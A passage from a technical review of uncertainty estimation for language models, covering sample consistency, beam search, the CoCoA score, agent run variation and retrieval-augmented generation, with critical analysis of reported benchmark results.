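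The experiments used eight datasets. CoQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions test question answering, CNN/DailyMail and XSum test summarizing news, and Spider, Spider-Realistic and BIRD test converting questions into database queries. The models produced 30 answers to each prompt, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5.

All three statements held on average in all eight datasets, and the difference was largest for Sim-Correct. Among the database tasks, the effect was strongest on Spider-Realistic, followed by BIRD and Spider. It was weaker for a model with extra training on database queries, perhaps because the training made its wrong answers less varied.

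An average over a whole dataset is limited evidence because pooling questions can make correct answers look more consistent than wrong ones even if, within each question, both are equally typical. This can happen when easy questions produce many similar correct answers and hard questions produce scattered wrong ones. Such a pattern would help identify hard questions but wouldn't help choose between answers to the same question. Xiao and colleagues recognize that dataset averages are a poor guide to individual questions, so they also tested smaller groups of questions. On Natural Questions, about 60% of groups of five or six questions passed the test for Sim-Any.

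The sampling method may also have strengthened the result. At a temperature of 1.5, a model is more likely to produce wrong answers that differ from the rest. When the researchers compared sampling methods on question answering, mixing temperatures gave a larger difference than sampling only at 0.25. For questions and summaries, they used word overlap to measure both similarity and correctness, so quirks of wording could affect both. The database results avoid this second problem because the researchers ran each query and checked whether it returned the right data.

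On Spider, using an answer's average similarity to the others as its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for the average log-probability of its tokens. A geometric mean, which penalizes low similarities more heavily, raised this to 0.76. The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.31 for eccentricity on Spider and 0.18 on CoQA. Scores that far below chance suggest that the test treated distance from the center as confidence instead of uncertainty. With the sign reversed, eccentricity would score 0.69 on Spider and 0.82 on CoQA, where the plain average also scores 0.82. The new scores' lead over eccentricity is therefore probably much smaller than reported.

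### Replacing random samples with beam search

When answers are short, random sampling produces many duplicates and a score that changes from run to run. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten samples for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and found that 30% to 50% were duplicates when the greedy answer had two to four tokens. Duplicates help estimate how probable an answer is, but ten draws give only a rough estimate. If a sampled answer is equally likely to match the greedy one or disagree with it completely, the estimated dissimilarity will typically be off by 0.16.

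Their alternative is beam search, which keeps the M most probable partial answers at each step and ends with M different token sequences. The program then weights each by its probability:

beam dissimilarity = sum over beams of w × (1 − similarity to the answer), where w = the beam's probability / total probability of all beams

Beam search gives the same result on every run, but it ignores every answer outside the beams. Fadeeva and colleagues state that, with ten beams, this method must have a smaller error than ten random samples whenever the beams hold more than 84% of the model's probability. The beams passed this threshold on 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions. However, the proof uses the largest error that random sampling could have, and the actual error may be smaller. Suppose the beams hold 85% of the probability and all match the greedy answer, while everything outside them disagrees.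 The true dissimilarity is 0.15, but the beam search estimate is 0, so its error is 0.15. Ten random samples would typically be off by 0.11. The case for beam search therefore depends on the experiments rather than this proof.

Beam search modestly improved average dissimilarity for all six models, raising the mean PRR from 0.42 to 0.45. The gain ranged from 0.001 for the base version of Qwen 3 8B to 0.046 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. Even with this gain, Gemma's PRR was 0.25, below the 0.29 for sequence probability. Beam search also improved the combined score, CoCoA.

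For semantic entropy, beam search raised PRR from 0.40 to 0.47 with the base version of Gemma. Some of that gain may come from a change of formula, because the researchers weighted groups equally for random samples but by probability for beams.

About five beams were enough for open questions and two for multiple choice. Beam search's advantage over random sampling disappeared once answers reached about seven tokens, when random samples repeat less often. Beam search also needs token probabilities, and one of the main attractions of consistency-based measures is that they can work without them.

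### Agents that act differently on each run

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching and opening documents, before it answers. Two runs can reach the same answer through different actions, so variation in the actions might also be a sign that the answer is unreliable.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave agents 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a document or finish with an answer. Mehta ran each question ten times with each of four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B), for a total of 8,000 runs.

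When the ten runs contained at most two distinct sequences of actions, accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model. With four or more, it was 41% to 65%. Mehta also reports AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.78 for detecting wrong majority answers, but these come from whichever measure worked best for each model. For three of the four models, that was the entropy of the final answers, which measures ordinary disagreement between answers, and for Gemini it was the number of distinct action sequences. Agreement on the second action alone had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60, close to chance.

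Hard questions could explain much of the pattern, since they may cause both varied actions and wrong answers. Mehta measured difficulty as average accuracy across the four models. After controlling for it, the correlation between accuracy and the number of action sequences was still clear for Gemini (−0.49), but weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each) and near zero for Claude (0.01). Mehta attributes Claude's result to its high consistency and accuracy, which left little variation to explain.

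Adjusting for difficulty may remove some of the effect under study, because the difficulty measure includes the model's own accuracy. The analysis also doesn't adjust for the number of steps in a run, and this may exaggerate the effect, because longer runs have more chances to diverge. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.74 with the number of distinct sequences.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to answer than for improving the answer. Taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised Llama's accuracy from 74% for a single run to 87%, but covered only 54% of the questions. The same rule raised Claude's accuracy from 82% to 88%, GPT-5's from 80% to 88%, and Gemini's from 72% to just 73%.

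Mehta also ran the models on 50 programming tasks, and they ranked in the same order, with Claude the most consistent and Llama the least. Mehta measured variation in the number of steps on these tasks but not success on the full set, so the evidence linking consistency to correctness comes from the HotpotQA questions. If an agent has permission to do more than answer questions, a repeated mistake could do harm on every run instead of only producing a wrong answer. *GraphACM* (2026), which proposes a graph-based measure of agents' actions, warns against using consistency alone to authorize consequential actions.

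## How does CoCoA combine the two, and what does it gain?

CoCoA multiplies a score based on an answer's token probabilities by the answer's average dissimilarity to other sampled answers. The dissimilarity is less sensitive to wording than the probability score. In the CoCoA paper, Vashurin and colleagues derive this product from minimum Bayes risk, a rule for choosing among possible answers.

### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss

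The most probable answer isn't always the best one to give. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) attributes some failures of ordinary decoding to this, since an answer's usefulness may not match its probability. Minimum Bayes risk instead selects the answer with the lowest expected loss. The loss r(y, y′) is the cost of answering y when the right answer is y′. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the method treats the model's own answers as a guide to what it might be:

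risk of y = average of r(y, y′) over answers y′ drawn from the model

According to *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025), researchers usually measure an answer's usefulness with a sentence-similarity metric and estimate its expected usefulness from samples.

Suppose someone asks a model which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and the model has three possible answers.

| Answer | Probability | Risk if any mismatch costs 1 | Risk if the loss is 1 − similarity |
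|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Paris | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| In Paris | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

If the loss is 1 for any mismatch, even a difference in wording, "London" has the lowest risk, although the model gives Paris more probability in total. If the loss is instead 1 minus similarity, the two Paris answers no longer add to each other's risk, and "London" has the highest risk.

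Both risks are familiar uncertainty scores. A loss of 1 for any mismatch gives 1 − p, where p is the sequence probability. A loss of 1 minus similarity gives average dissimilarity. CoCoA's loss multiplies dissimilarity by a term u(y), which is higher when the model is less confident in the answer:

r(y, y′) = u(y) × (1 − similarity of y and y′)

Because u(y) doesn't depend on y′, it is the same for every sample and can move outside the average:

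CoCoA = u(y) × average dissimilarity between y and the samples

In the earlier examples, a three-token answer had a negative log-probability of 1.02, and "Shrewsbury" had an average dissimilarity of 0.40. An answer with both values would have a CoCoA score of 1.02 × 0.40 = 0.41. If its average dissimilarity were 0.80 instead, the score would double to 0.82.

The paper tests three versions, with u as the negative log-probability, perplexity or mean token entropy. Its "perplexity" is the average negative log-probability per token, without the exponential in the usual formula. For the three-token answer, this is 1.02 / 3 = 0.34, while the usual formula gives 1.41.

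### How far the derivation justifies the product

Vashurin and colleagues put the product into the loss, so minimum Bayes risk doesn't imply that the terms should be multiplied. With a loss of u(y) + (1 − similarity), the same steps would give a score that adds the terms. The derivation shows that CoCoA is an expected loss, but not that this loss is better than another.

CoCoA's loss is also odd because it depends on the probability the model gave its answer. A loss normally describes the harm done by a wrong answer, and telling someone "London" when the answer is Paris does the same harm whether the model gave London a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Vashurin and colleagues say they make no formal theoretical statements, so the case for multiplying has to come from experiments.

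Another gap is that minimum Bayes risk applies to the answer with the lowest risk, while most systems show the greedy answer. Vashurin and colleagues treat the greedy answer as the only candidate, so it has the lowest risk by default. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) follows the theory more closely. It computes the best response from a structured representation of the samples, even if the model never generated it, and uses that response's risk as the uncertainty score.

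This is less of a problem than it may seem, because an answer's expected loss is meaningful even if another answer's would have been lower. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024) argues that the score should match how the system chooses its answer. If the system shows a random sample, this leads to something like average pairwise dissimilarity, and if it shows the greedy answer, the natural choice is dissimilarity to that answer. The paper also warns that a theoretically grounded score may not beat simpler ones, particularly if the model is badly calibrated.

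Showing the greedy answer can also improve accuracy. Vashurin and colleagues compared it with the most typical sample, the one that agreed most with the other samples. On GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 55% right with greedy decoding but only 35% with the most typical sample. The samples were drawn at a temperature of 1, which probably led to more mistakes in multi-step solutions. On TriviaQA, the most typical sample was slightly better.

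CoCoA also worked when the researchers scored these typical samples. On question answering with Llama, PRR was 0.527 for CoCoA with negative log-probability, 0.504 for average dissimilarity and 0.415 for sequence probability. This setup still doesn't fully match the theory, because the chosen sample minimizes dissimilarity alone, not CoCoA's product.

### When all the samples agree

If every sample means the same as the answer, the average dissimilarity is zero, so the CoCoA score is also zero, however improbable the answer is. For example, a long sentence saying that Paris hosted the Games might have a probability of 0.001 and a negative log-probability of 6.9. If all the samples also give Paris as the host, the sentence's CoCoA score is 0.

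That is the right result if the probability is low only because the wording is unusual, but it hides the error if the samples all repeat the same mistake. A few samples can also agree by chance. If a model gives 10% of its probability to a different meaning, ten samples will all miss it 35% of the time. And when many answers have a score of zero, CoCoA can't rank them, even if their probabilities differ greatly.

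Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for high-risk uses, which takes the larger of the two terms:

larger-of-two score = max(u(y), average dissimilarity)

With values of 1.02 and 0.40, the score is 1.02, and it stays at 1.02 if the samples all agree. The researchers expect this rule to accept fewer answers but also fewer uncertain ones, though they didn't test it.

Written this way, with negative log-probability as u, the rule makes no real use of the samples. A sample identical to the answer has a dissimilarity of 0, and any other sample has at most 1. If the samples come from the same distribution as the probabilities, average dissimilarity therefore can't exceed 1 − p, the chance that a sample differs from the answer, except through sampling error. Negative log-probability is never less than 1 − p, so it is always the larger term, and the rule ranks answers exactly as sequence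 probability does. To be useful, the rule needs both terms on a comparable scale. For example, an engineer could use labelled data to convert each term into an estimated chance of error before taking the larger.

### Results on base models

Vashurin and colleagues note that earlier methods of combining the two kinds of evidence often failed to beat simpler scores consistently. Their experiments used three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. Base models are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions.

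The seven datasets covered three tasks: question answering (TriviaQA, CoQA, MMLU and GSM8k), translation into English (two sets of French and German sentences) and summarization (XSum). The table gives the PRR for greedy answers, averaged over the datasets for each task.

| Model and task | Average dissimilarity | Sequence probability | CoCoA with sequence probability | Perplexity | CoCoA with perplexity |
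|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, questions | 0.437 | 0.409 | 0.451 | 0.381 | 0.454 |
| Llama, translation | 0.421 | 0.399 | 0.519 | 0.386 | 0.481 |
| Llama, summaries | 0.024 | 0.328 | 0.378 | 0.369 | 0.387 |
| Mistral, questions | 0.471 | 0.475 | 0.509 | 0.424 | 0.494 |
| Mistral, translation | 0.392 | 0.383 | 0.497 | 0.427 | 0.472 |
| Mistral, summaries | 0.051 | 0.287 | 0.330 | 0.204 | 0.286 |
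| Falcon, questions | 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.511 | 0.456 | 0.523 |
| Falcon, translation | 0.416 | 0.356 | 0.505 | 0.450 | 0.508 |
| Falcon, summaries | 0.226 | 0.201 | 0.257 | 0.155 | 0.229 |

In every row, each version of CoCoA beat both of the measures it combines. CoCoA also beat other scores that use both samples and probabilities. On Llama's answers to questions, for example, semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.356, and SAR, which gives more weight to relevant tokens and to answers that resemble the other samples, had 0.414.

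The gain varies a lot by task. With sequence probability as the confidence term, CoCoA beat the better of its two components by 0.09 to 0.11 on translation, 0.03 to 0.05 on summarization and only 0.01 to 0.03 on question answering. With perplexity as the confidence term, the score for Llama's summaries rose only from 0.369 to 0.387.

Llama's results on the separate question-answering datasets show where the small gain comes from.

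| Dataset | Sequence probability | Average dissimilarity | CoCoA with sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.277 | 0.375 | 0.349 |
| TriviaQA | 0.526 | 0.614 | 0.597 |
| MMLU | 0.508 | 0.391 | 0.485 |
| GSM8k | 0.324 | 0.368 | 0.372 |

CoCoA was worse than average dissimilarity on CoQA and TriviaQA, and worse than sequence probability on MMLU. It still has the best average because it came close to the better of these two scores on each dataset, while each score alone did badly on at least one. This makes CoCoA useful to an operator who doesn't know in advance which score will suit the questions, though one who does know may do better with that score alone.

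MMLU was the exception for all three models. Its answers are single letters, so their wording can't vary. If similarity is 1 for the same letter and 0 for a different one, average dissimilarity is a rough estimate of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the model's answer, which the model already provides exactly.

The translation results are stronger evidence that the two scores complement each other. For Llama's German-to-English translations, CoCoA had a PRR of 0.582, compared with 0.456 for sequence probability alone and 0.453 for average dissimilarity alone.

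None of these figures has error bars. Vashurin and colleagues say that repeating the experiments would have taken too much computation (the study used about 400 GPU-days), and that three models on seven datasets are equivalent to 21 independent runs. But the models answered the same questions, so the runs aren't independent. They also can't show how much a single result would change with new samples. CoCoA beat sequence probability in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, and the other three were all on MMLU, so its advantage over sequence probability is very likely real. But a difference as small as the one between 0.437 and 0.451 could be due to chance.

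### Multiplying or adding

Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the two terms instead of multiplying them. Averaged over the 21 combinations, adding lowered PRR from 0.471 to 0.415 when u was the negative log-probability. With perplexity, it made almost no difference (0.461 for adding and 0.462 for multiplying). They say adding does worse because it ignores the interaction between the terms, but this doesn't explain why it does about as well as multiplying with perplexity.

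A simpler explanation is scale. Negative log-probability grows with every token and might reach 30 for a long sentence, while dissimilarity never exceeds 1. Consider two 50-token translations:

| | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 30 | 31 |
| Average per token | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Average dissimilarity | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sum with negative log-probability | 30.6 | 31.1 |
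| Sum with the per-token average | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Product with negative log-probability | 18 | 3.1 |

The samples disagree much more with A, but the sum with negative log-probability still makes B look more uncertain. The product and the sum with the per-token average both make A look more uncertain.

If this explanation is right, adding dissimilarity to negative log-probability should hardly change the results for long outputs. The paper's results support this. On translation, summaries and math problems, the sum's PRR was within 0.01 of the PRR for sequence probability alone for every model. On CoQA and TriviaQA, where answers are short, adding dissimilarity raised PRR by 0.01 to 0.04.

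Multiplication avoids the problem because rescaling one term changes every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A sum could also avoid it with a suitable weight on one term. An earlier method, BSDetector, uses such a weight to add a model's stated confidence to its consistency, and Vashurin and colleagues consider having to choose the weight a limitation. They didn't test a weighted sum of CoCoA's terms, so the clearest advantage of multiplying is that it doesn't require tuning a weight.

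One result doesn't fit the scale explanation. Adding dissimilarity to mean token entropy, another per-token average, gave a PRR of −0.279 for Mistral's summaries, although each term alone had a positive PRR. The same sum did about as well as the product when the researchers scored sampled answers instead of greedy ones, so an error in the greedy calculation seems more likely than a real effect.

Multiplying can also fail if the confidence term barely varies. When u is 1 − p, it is close to 1 for almost every long text, so the product is little more than average dissimilarity. On Mistral's summaries, this version had a PRR of 0.059, close to the 0.051 for dissimilarity alone and far below the 0.330 for the version with negative log-probability. The two versions' results also differ on Llama's summaries, although Vashurin and colleagues describe the results as similar overall.

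Averaging the samples' dissimilarity to each other, instead of to the greedy answer, made less difference to CoCoA. It lowered the mean PRR from 0.471 to 0.459.

### The choice of similarity measure and judge

CoCoA's main results use a cross-encoder, a small model that reads two texts together and outputs a similarity score from 0 to 1. The researchers compared it with word overlap (ROUGE-L), an entailment model, and AlignScore, a model that checks whether one text is factually consistent with another.

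The choice of similarity measure can determine whether CoCoA improves on sequence probability. For Mistral's German-to-English translations, CoCoA's PRR was 0.595 with the cross-encoder, 0.546 with word overlap, 0.477 with entailment and 0.445 with AlignScore. Sequence probability, which needs no samples, scored 0.451. For the same model on TriviaQA, entailment was slightly better than the cross-encoder (0.677 against 0.671).

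AlignScore did well on summaries. For Llama, it raised the PRR of CoCoA with perplexity from 0.380 to 0.422. However, some of this gain may come from the researchers also using AlignScore to judge the quality of the summaries.

The researchers repeated their main tests with different judges, using MetricX for translations and GPT-4o for questions. CoCoA still did better on translation. On Llama's German-to-English translations, it had a PRR of 0.451, compared with 0.274 for sequence probability. The results for questions were more mixed. Semantic density, which measures how closely a model's other likely answers cluster around the one shown, beat every version of CoCoA on TriviaQA for Llama (0.650 against at most 0.634), but scored only 0.069 on CoQA.

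Changing the judge had a much larger effect when the researchers scored the most probable of several samples instead of the greedy answer. On Falcon's solutions to GSM8k, CoCoA with perplexity had a perfect PRR of 1.000 under the original accuracy measure, but only 0.128 when GPT-4o judged the same solutions. The two judges must have disagreed about many of them. The perfect score was also easier to reach because only 21% of the solutions were correct and the test stopped after discarding the most uncertain half. CoCoA needed only to place every correct solution in the other half.

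### Larger models and models that follow instructions

Vashurin and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 12B, another base model. Averaged over the seven datasets, PRR rose from 0.43 for sequence probability to 0.50 for CoCoA, about the same gain as for the smaller models (0.41 to 0.47). MMLU was again the exception, with PRR falling from 0.630 to 0.617.

Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another, need a different version of CoCoA. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes one that measures dissimilarity along the steps of a single generation. On LLaDA-1.5, this version had a mean PRR of 0.35. The perplexity of the finished answers under GPT-2, a much older model, had a PRR of 0.05, but this is a weak baseline.

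Most models that people use have been further trained to follow instructions, which can change both their token probabilities and how much their answers vary. The evidence for CoCoA on these models is weaker. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested it on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, with ten samples per question and at most 500 questions per dataset.

| Dataset | AUROC of sequence probability | AUROC of CoCoA |
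|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.838 | 0.786 |

The two gains are small enough to be due to chance with so few questions. The loss on GSM8K is larger and conflicts with the base-model results, where CoCoA beat sequence probability on the same benchmark for all four models.

CoCoA was still useful for deciding which answers to accept. When Hobelsberger and colleagues converted its scores to a 0-to-1 confidence scale and kept only answers that scored above 0.8, accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 61% to 87%, with 53% of questions answered. On GSM8K it rose from 68% to 89%, with 39% answered. They don't give the same figures for sequence probability, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement required the extra samples.

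*Why Don't You Know?* compared 16 scores on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and CoCoA didn't have the highest PRR in any of the four settings. Semantic density was highest on clear questions with one correct answer (0.741, against 0.594 for sequence probability) and on ambiguous questions (0.660). Monte Carlo sequence entropy was highest when several answers were correct (0.643), and the Laplacian score was highest when questions were ambiguous and also had several correct answers (0.546).

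## What does variation in retrieved documents reveal?

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to supplement what the model learned in training. A search engine finds passages related to the user's question in a collection of documents. The program puts the best few into the prompt, and the model answers from them.

Retrieval adds a source of error because the search can return the wrong passage. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the top passage describes another bridge of the same name that opened in 1921. All ten sampled answers may be "1921" because they use the same passage, so average dissimilarity and semantic entropy are both zero. If a reworded search finds the right passage and the answer changes to 1912, the disagreement shows a problem that sampling alone would have missed.

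### Two kinds of retrieval variance

"Retrieval variance" can mean either the spread of the search engine's relevance scores or changes in the answer when the retrieved passages change. The two need separate treatment because the spread of scores does not directly measure anything about the answer.

Relevance scores measure how well each passage matches the query. If the top five passages score 14, 9, 8, 8 and 8, the standard deviation is 2.3 and one passage clearly stands out. If they score 9, 9, 8, 8 and 8, the standard deviation is 0.5. Search researchers use this spread to predict how hard a query is, and usually take a wide spread as a sign of an easy one. But a narrow spread may mean either that the search found nothing useful or that it found five equally good passages.

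A high relevance score also doesn't mean that a passage contains the answer. The passage about the wrong bridge would match the query well. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, cite earlier work in which passage relevance labels correlated poorly with how well a model answered questions. If those labels are a poor guide, the spread of automatic relevance scores is unlikely to predict answer quality well on its own.

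Changes in the answer are more direct evidence, but they usually require the system to search and answer again.

### How passages change the model's confidence

A relevant passage often makes the model more confident. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared the average log-probability per token of answers written with and without relevant passages. They tested three models on four datasets, using only questions that the model answered correctly both ways. Log-probability rose significantly in 7 of the 12 combinations. None of those seven involved Natural Questions, where log-probability fell for two of the three models.

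Passages that are on topic but don't support the answer can stop a model from answering correctly. Yeh and Li gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B such passages with TriviaQA questions that it could answer from memory. It answered 8.5% of the questions correctly and 29.7% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. When the passage was about something unrelated, it declined 97.6% of the time. Swapping in random passages is therefore a poor test of an answer, because the model may decline even when it could answer from memory.

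Uncertainty estimates often fall when a retrieved passage leads a model to a wrong answer, although they should rise. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) reports scores before and after retrieval for these cases, which it calls "negatively changed". Semantic entropy fell in all nine settings, from 5.48 to 4.68 in one and from 5.37 to 3.44 in another. The entropy of whole answers also fell in all nine, in one case from 1.96 to 0.22. Consistency-based measures have the same problem. In one setting, the Laplacian score fell from 2.88 to 1.75, which means that the samples agreed more closely after retrieval.

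These drops mean that a threshold tuned before adding search would let more wrong answers pass, so an operator would have to retune it. The scores may still rank answers well, because scores for correct answers may fall even further.

One remedy is to check how much the model's confidence depends on the passage. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) introduces LeMUQ, which does this for questions about images. It recalculates the token probabilities of the model's answer without the passage, without the image and without either. If "Canary Islands" has a high probability only when the passage is present, the answer is only as reliable as the passage. A small trained model combines these probabilities with the original ones into one score. LeMUQ's average AUROC was 0.88, a reported improvement of 3.8%, but results were mixed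 when it was applied to a model it hadn't been trained on.

### Accuracy and certainty when the search goes wrong

In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested eight RAG methods on eight datasets, which they converted to multiple-choice questions. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of options instead of a single answer. The method uses questions with known answers to find a probability cutoff that would keep the correct option about 90% of the time, then keeps every option above that cutoff on new questions. For example, with a cutoff of 0.15 and option probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains two options. Larger sets mean more uncertainty. The benchmark averages the set sizes from this cutoff rule and a similar one.

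The researchers added ten irrelevant documents to the ten the system had retrieved, to simulate a bad search. The table gives results for the simplest RAG method with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Dataset | Measure | No search | Search | Search plus irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialFact (checking claims) | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| | Set size | 2.55 | 2.05 | 2.36 |
| LCA (questions about code changes) | Accuracy | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
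| | Set size | 4.64 | 2.46 | 4.47 |
| ODEX (short programming tasks) | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| | Set size | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.64 |

On DialFact, the system was no more accurate with irrelevant documents than without search, but part of the gain in certainty remained, since its sets were still smaller. Some of the difference in set size may come from calibration, because the sets contained the correct option 93% of the time without search and 90% with the irrelevant documents. Irrelevant documents did little harm on ODEX, where the model already did well without search.

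Across the RAG methods, higher accuracy went with smaller sets (a correlation of −0.76). But this partly follows from how the sets are built, because a model that often gives the correct option a low probability needs larger sets to include it 90% of the time. Average set size also doesn't show whether a system's wrong answers have larger sets than its right ones. Results on HealthVer, a dataset of health claims, suggest that the difference can be very small. With search, accuracy was 88% on claims the model had judged correctly from memory and 27% on the others, but the average set sizes were 2.59 and 2.69 out of three options.

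Disagreement between passages can also exaggerate uncertainty. REPLUG, one of the eight methods, runs the model separately on each passage and averages the predictions. On ODEX it was as accurate as the simple method (86%), but its sets were twice as large (3.50 options against 1.69). An unhelpful passage may spread the model's probability over several options even though it gives no reason to doubt the answer that a better passage supports.

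### Predicting whether a passage will help

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata avoid this problem by looking for the best passage instead of averaging over all of them. They train a small model to predict how useful a passage will be to a particular language model. To collect training data, they give the language model one passage at a time and record its answer. In their example, "Who sings does he love me with Reba?", Gemma 2 9B gives the correct answer, Linda Davis, from one passage and Trisha Yearwood from another. The formula for each passage's utility is:

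utility = (accuracy + entailment) / 2

Accuracy is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Entailment measures how strongly the passage supports the answer, from 0 to 1. If entailment is 0.8, the utility is 0.9 for a right answer and 0.4 for a wrong one.

The small model learns from pairs of passages which one is more useful, and also learns to predict whether the answer will be right. The system's confidence is the highest predicted utility among its five passages. When the researchers ranked the passages in each pair by entailment alone, average AUROC for Gemma fell from 0.79 to 0.71. It therefore matters whether the language model can answer correctly from a passage, as well as whether the passage supports the answer.

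The researchers compared passage utility with several other scores on six sets of short questions. One of these, P(true), is the probability the language model gives to "True" when it is shown its answer and ten samples and asked whether the answer is true. The table gives AUROC for passage utility and three of the other scores, averaged over the six datasets.

| Score | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
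|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| P(true) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Passage utility | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Much of passage utility's lead over P(true) comes from RefuNQ, a dataset that includes questions about things that don't exist, such as "the Requirtion". No search can find a useful passage about these, and passage utility scored 0.80 to 0.82 on this dataset, while P(true) scored 0.62 to 0.68. Without RefuNQ, the two methods tie for Llama, and passage utility leads by about 0.06 for Gemma and 0.04 for Mistral.

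Passage utility takes little compute, since it needs only five passes through a small model and no extra answers. However, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each language model and almost every dataset. When they trained one for Gemma on SQuAD and tested it on other datasets, AUROC stayed at 0.82 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.84 to 0.73 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.57 on WebQuestions.

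The score also depends only on the question and the passages, so it is the same whatever the model answers. In one failure, the passages shared many words with a question about a magazine and received high scores. None was about the correct magazine, *National Geographic*, and Gemma named the wrong one.

### Changing the search

Some systems search several times, using what they find at one step to decide what to look for next. An early mistake can then affect every later search. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, test answers from such systems by deliberately disturbing the process. Their method, R2C, first records a normal run and its answer. It then produces ten more runs, each with one of three changes chosen at random:

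- **Query paraphrasing** rewords a search query, which may bring up different documents.
- **Critical rethinking** has the model treat the information found so far as unhelpful and search again.
- **Answer validation** has the model check whether the documents support its final answer and whether that answer addresses the question. If not, the model continues searching.

The first two changes happen at a random step, and the system then continues as usual. Confidence is the share of the ten new answers that match the original, so seven matches give a confidence of 0.7.

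The researchers tested five search systems on 500 questions from each of three datasets, using Qwen 2.5 7B as the language model. Several baselines also count matching answers but differ in how much of the run they repeat.

| Method | What it repeats | Average AUROC | Different documents retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RrrC | Only the final step, with the same documents | 0.706 | 5.8 |
| Self-consistency | The whole run | 0.743 | 15.4 |
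| ReaC | Everything after a random step | 0.765 | 16.4 |
| R2C | Everything after a deliberate change | 0.820 | 24.7 |

R2C's average AUROC was 0.053 higher than that of the best baseline, P(true). Semantic entropy averaged 0.575, and the entropy of whole answers did slightly worse than chance, at 0.488. R2C also led on average with two other language models, by 0.04 with Gemma 2 9B and 0.09 with GPT-4o-mini.

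Varying the documents seems to help, since the methods in the table that retrieved more of them ranked answers better. But the table doesn't isolate that effect, because R2C also has the model check its work. With one system, Self-Ask, using only this check, called answer validation, worked better than mixing all three changes. Some of R2C's gain may therefore come from the check and not from the new documents.

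R2C reached an AUROC of about 0.77 with three extra runs, roughly what self-consistency and ReaC achieved with ten. It generated about 700 tokens, compared with 1,700 for the other two methods. The advantage was clearest on questions that require several facts. On PopQA, where one fact is usually enough, R2C did no better than the other methods for three of the five systems when every method generated the same number of tokens.

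The scores can also help choose between systems. Soudani and colleagues ran all five systems on each question, grouped matching answers and picked the group with the highest total confidence. This method gave the exact reference answer 39.9% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the best single system. A perfect choice among the five would have reached 47.4%.

### Deciding when to search

Uncertainty scores can also help a system decide whether to search at all. Looking for evidence when the model lacks it is one form of adaptability. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues (2025) compared 35 ways of making this decision: 27 general uncertainty scores and 8 methods that are more specialized.

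With the general scores, Llama 3.1 8B first answers without searching. A classifier trained on other questions then uses the score to decide whether the model should search once and answer again. The specialized methods are usually more elaborate. IRCoT, for example, searches after each reasoning step until it has an answer, while DRAGIN searches whenever the model is uncertain about an important word. AdaptiveRAG uses a trained classifier to choose between no search, one search and several. Rowen Hybrid compares answers across two languages and across models.

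The table averages results over three datasets of simple questions and three of questions that require several facts, with 500 questions in each. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. Maximum entropy is the highest next-token entropy at any position in the answer.

| Method | Accuracy, simple questions | Accuracy, multi-fact questions | Model calls per question | Searches per question |
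|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9% | 23.7% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 47.3% | 29.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 48.9% | 29.7% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| IRCoT | 45.1% | 34.3% | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 47.0% | 33.6% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 34.0% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
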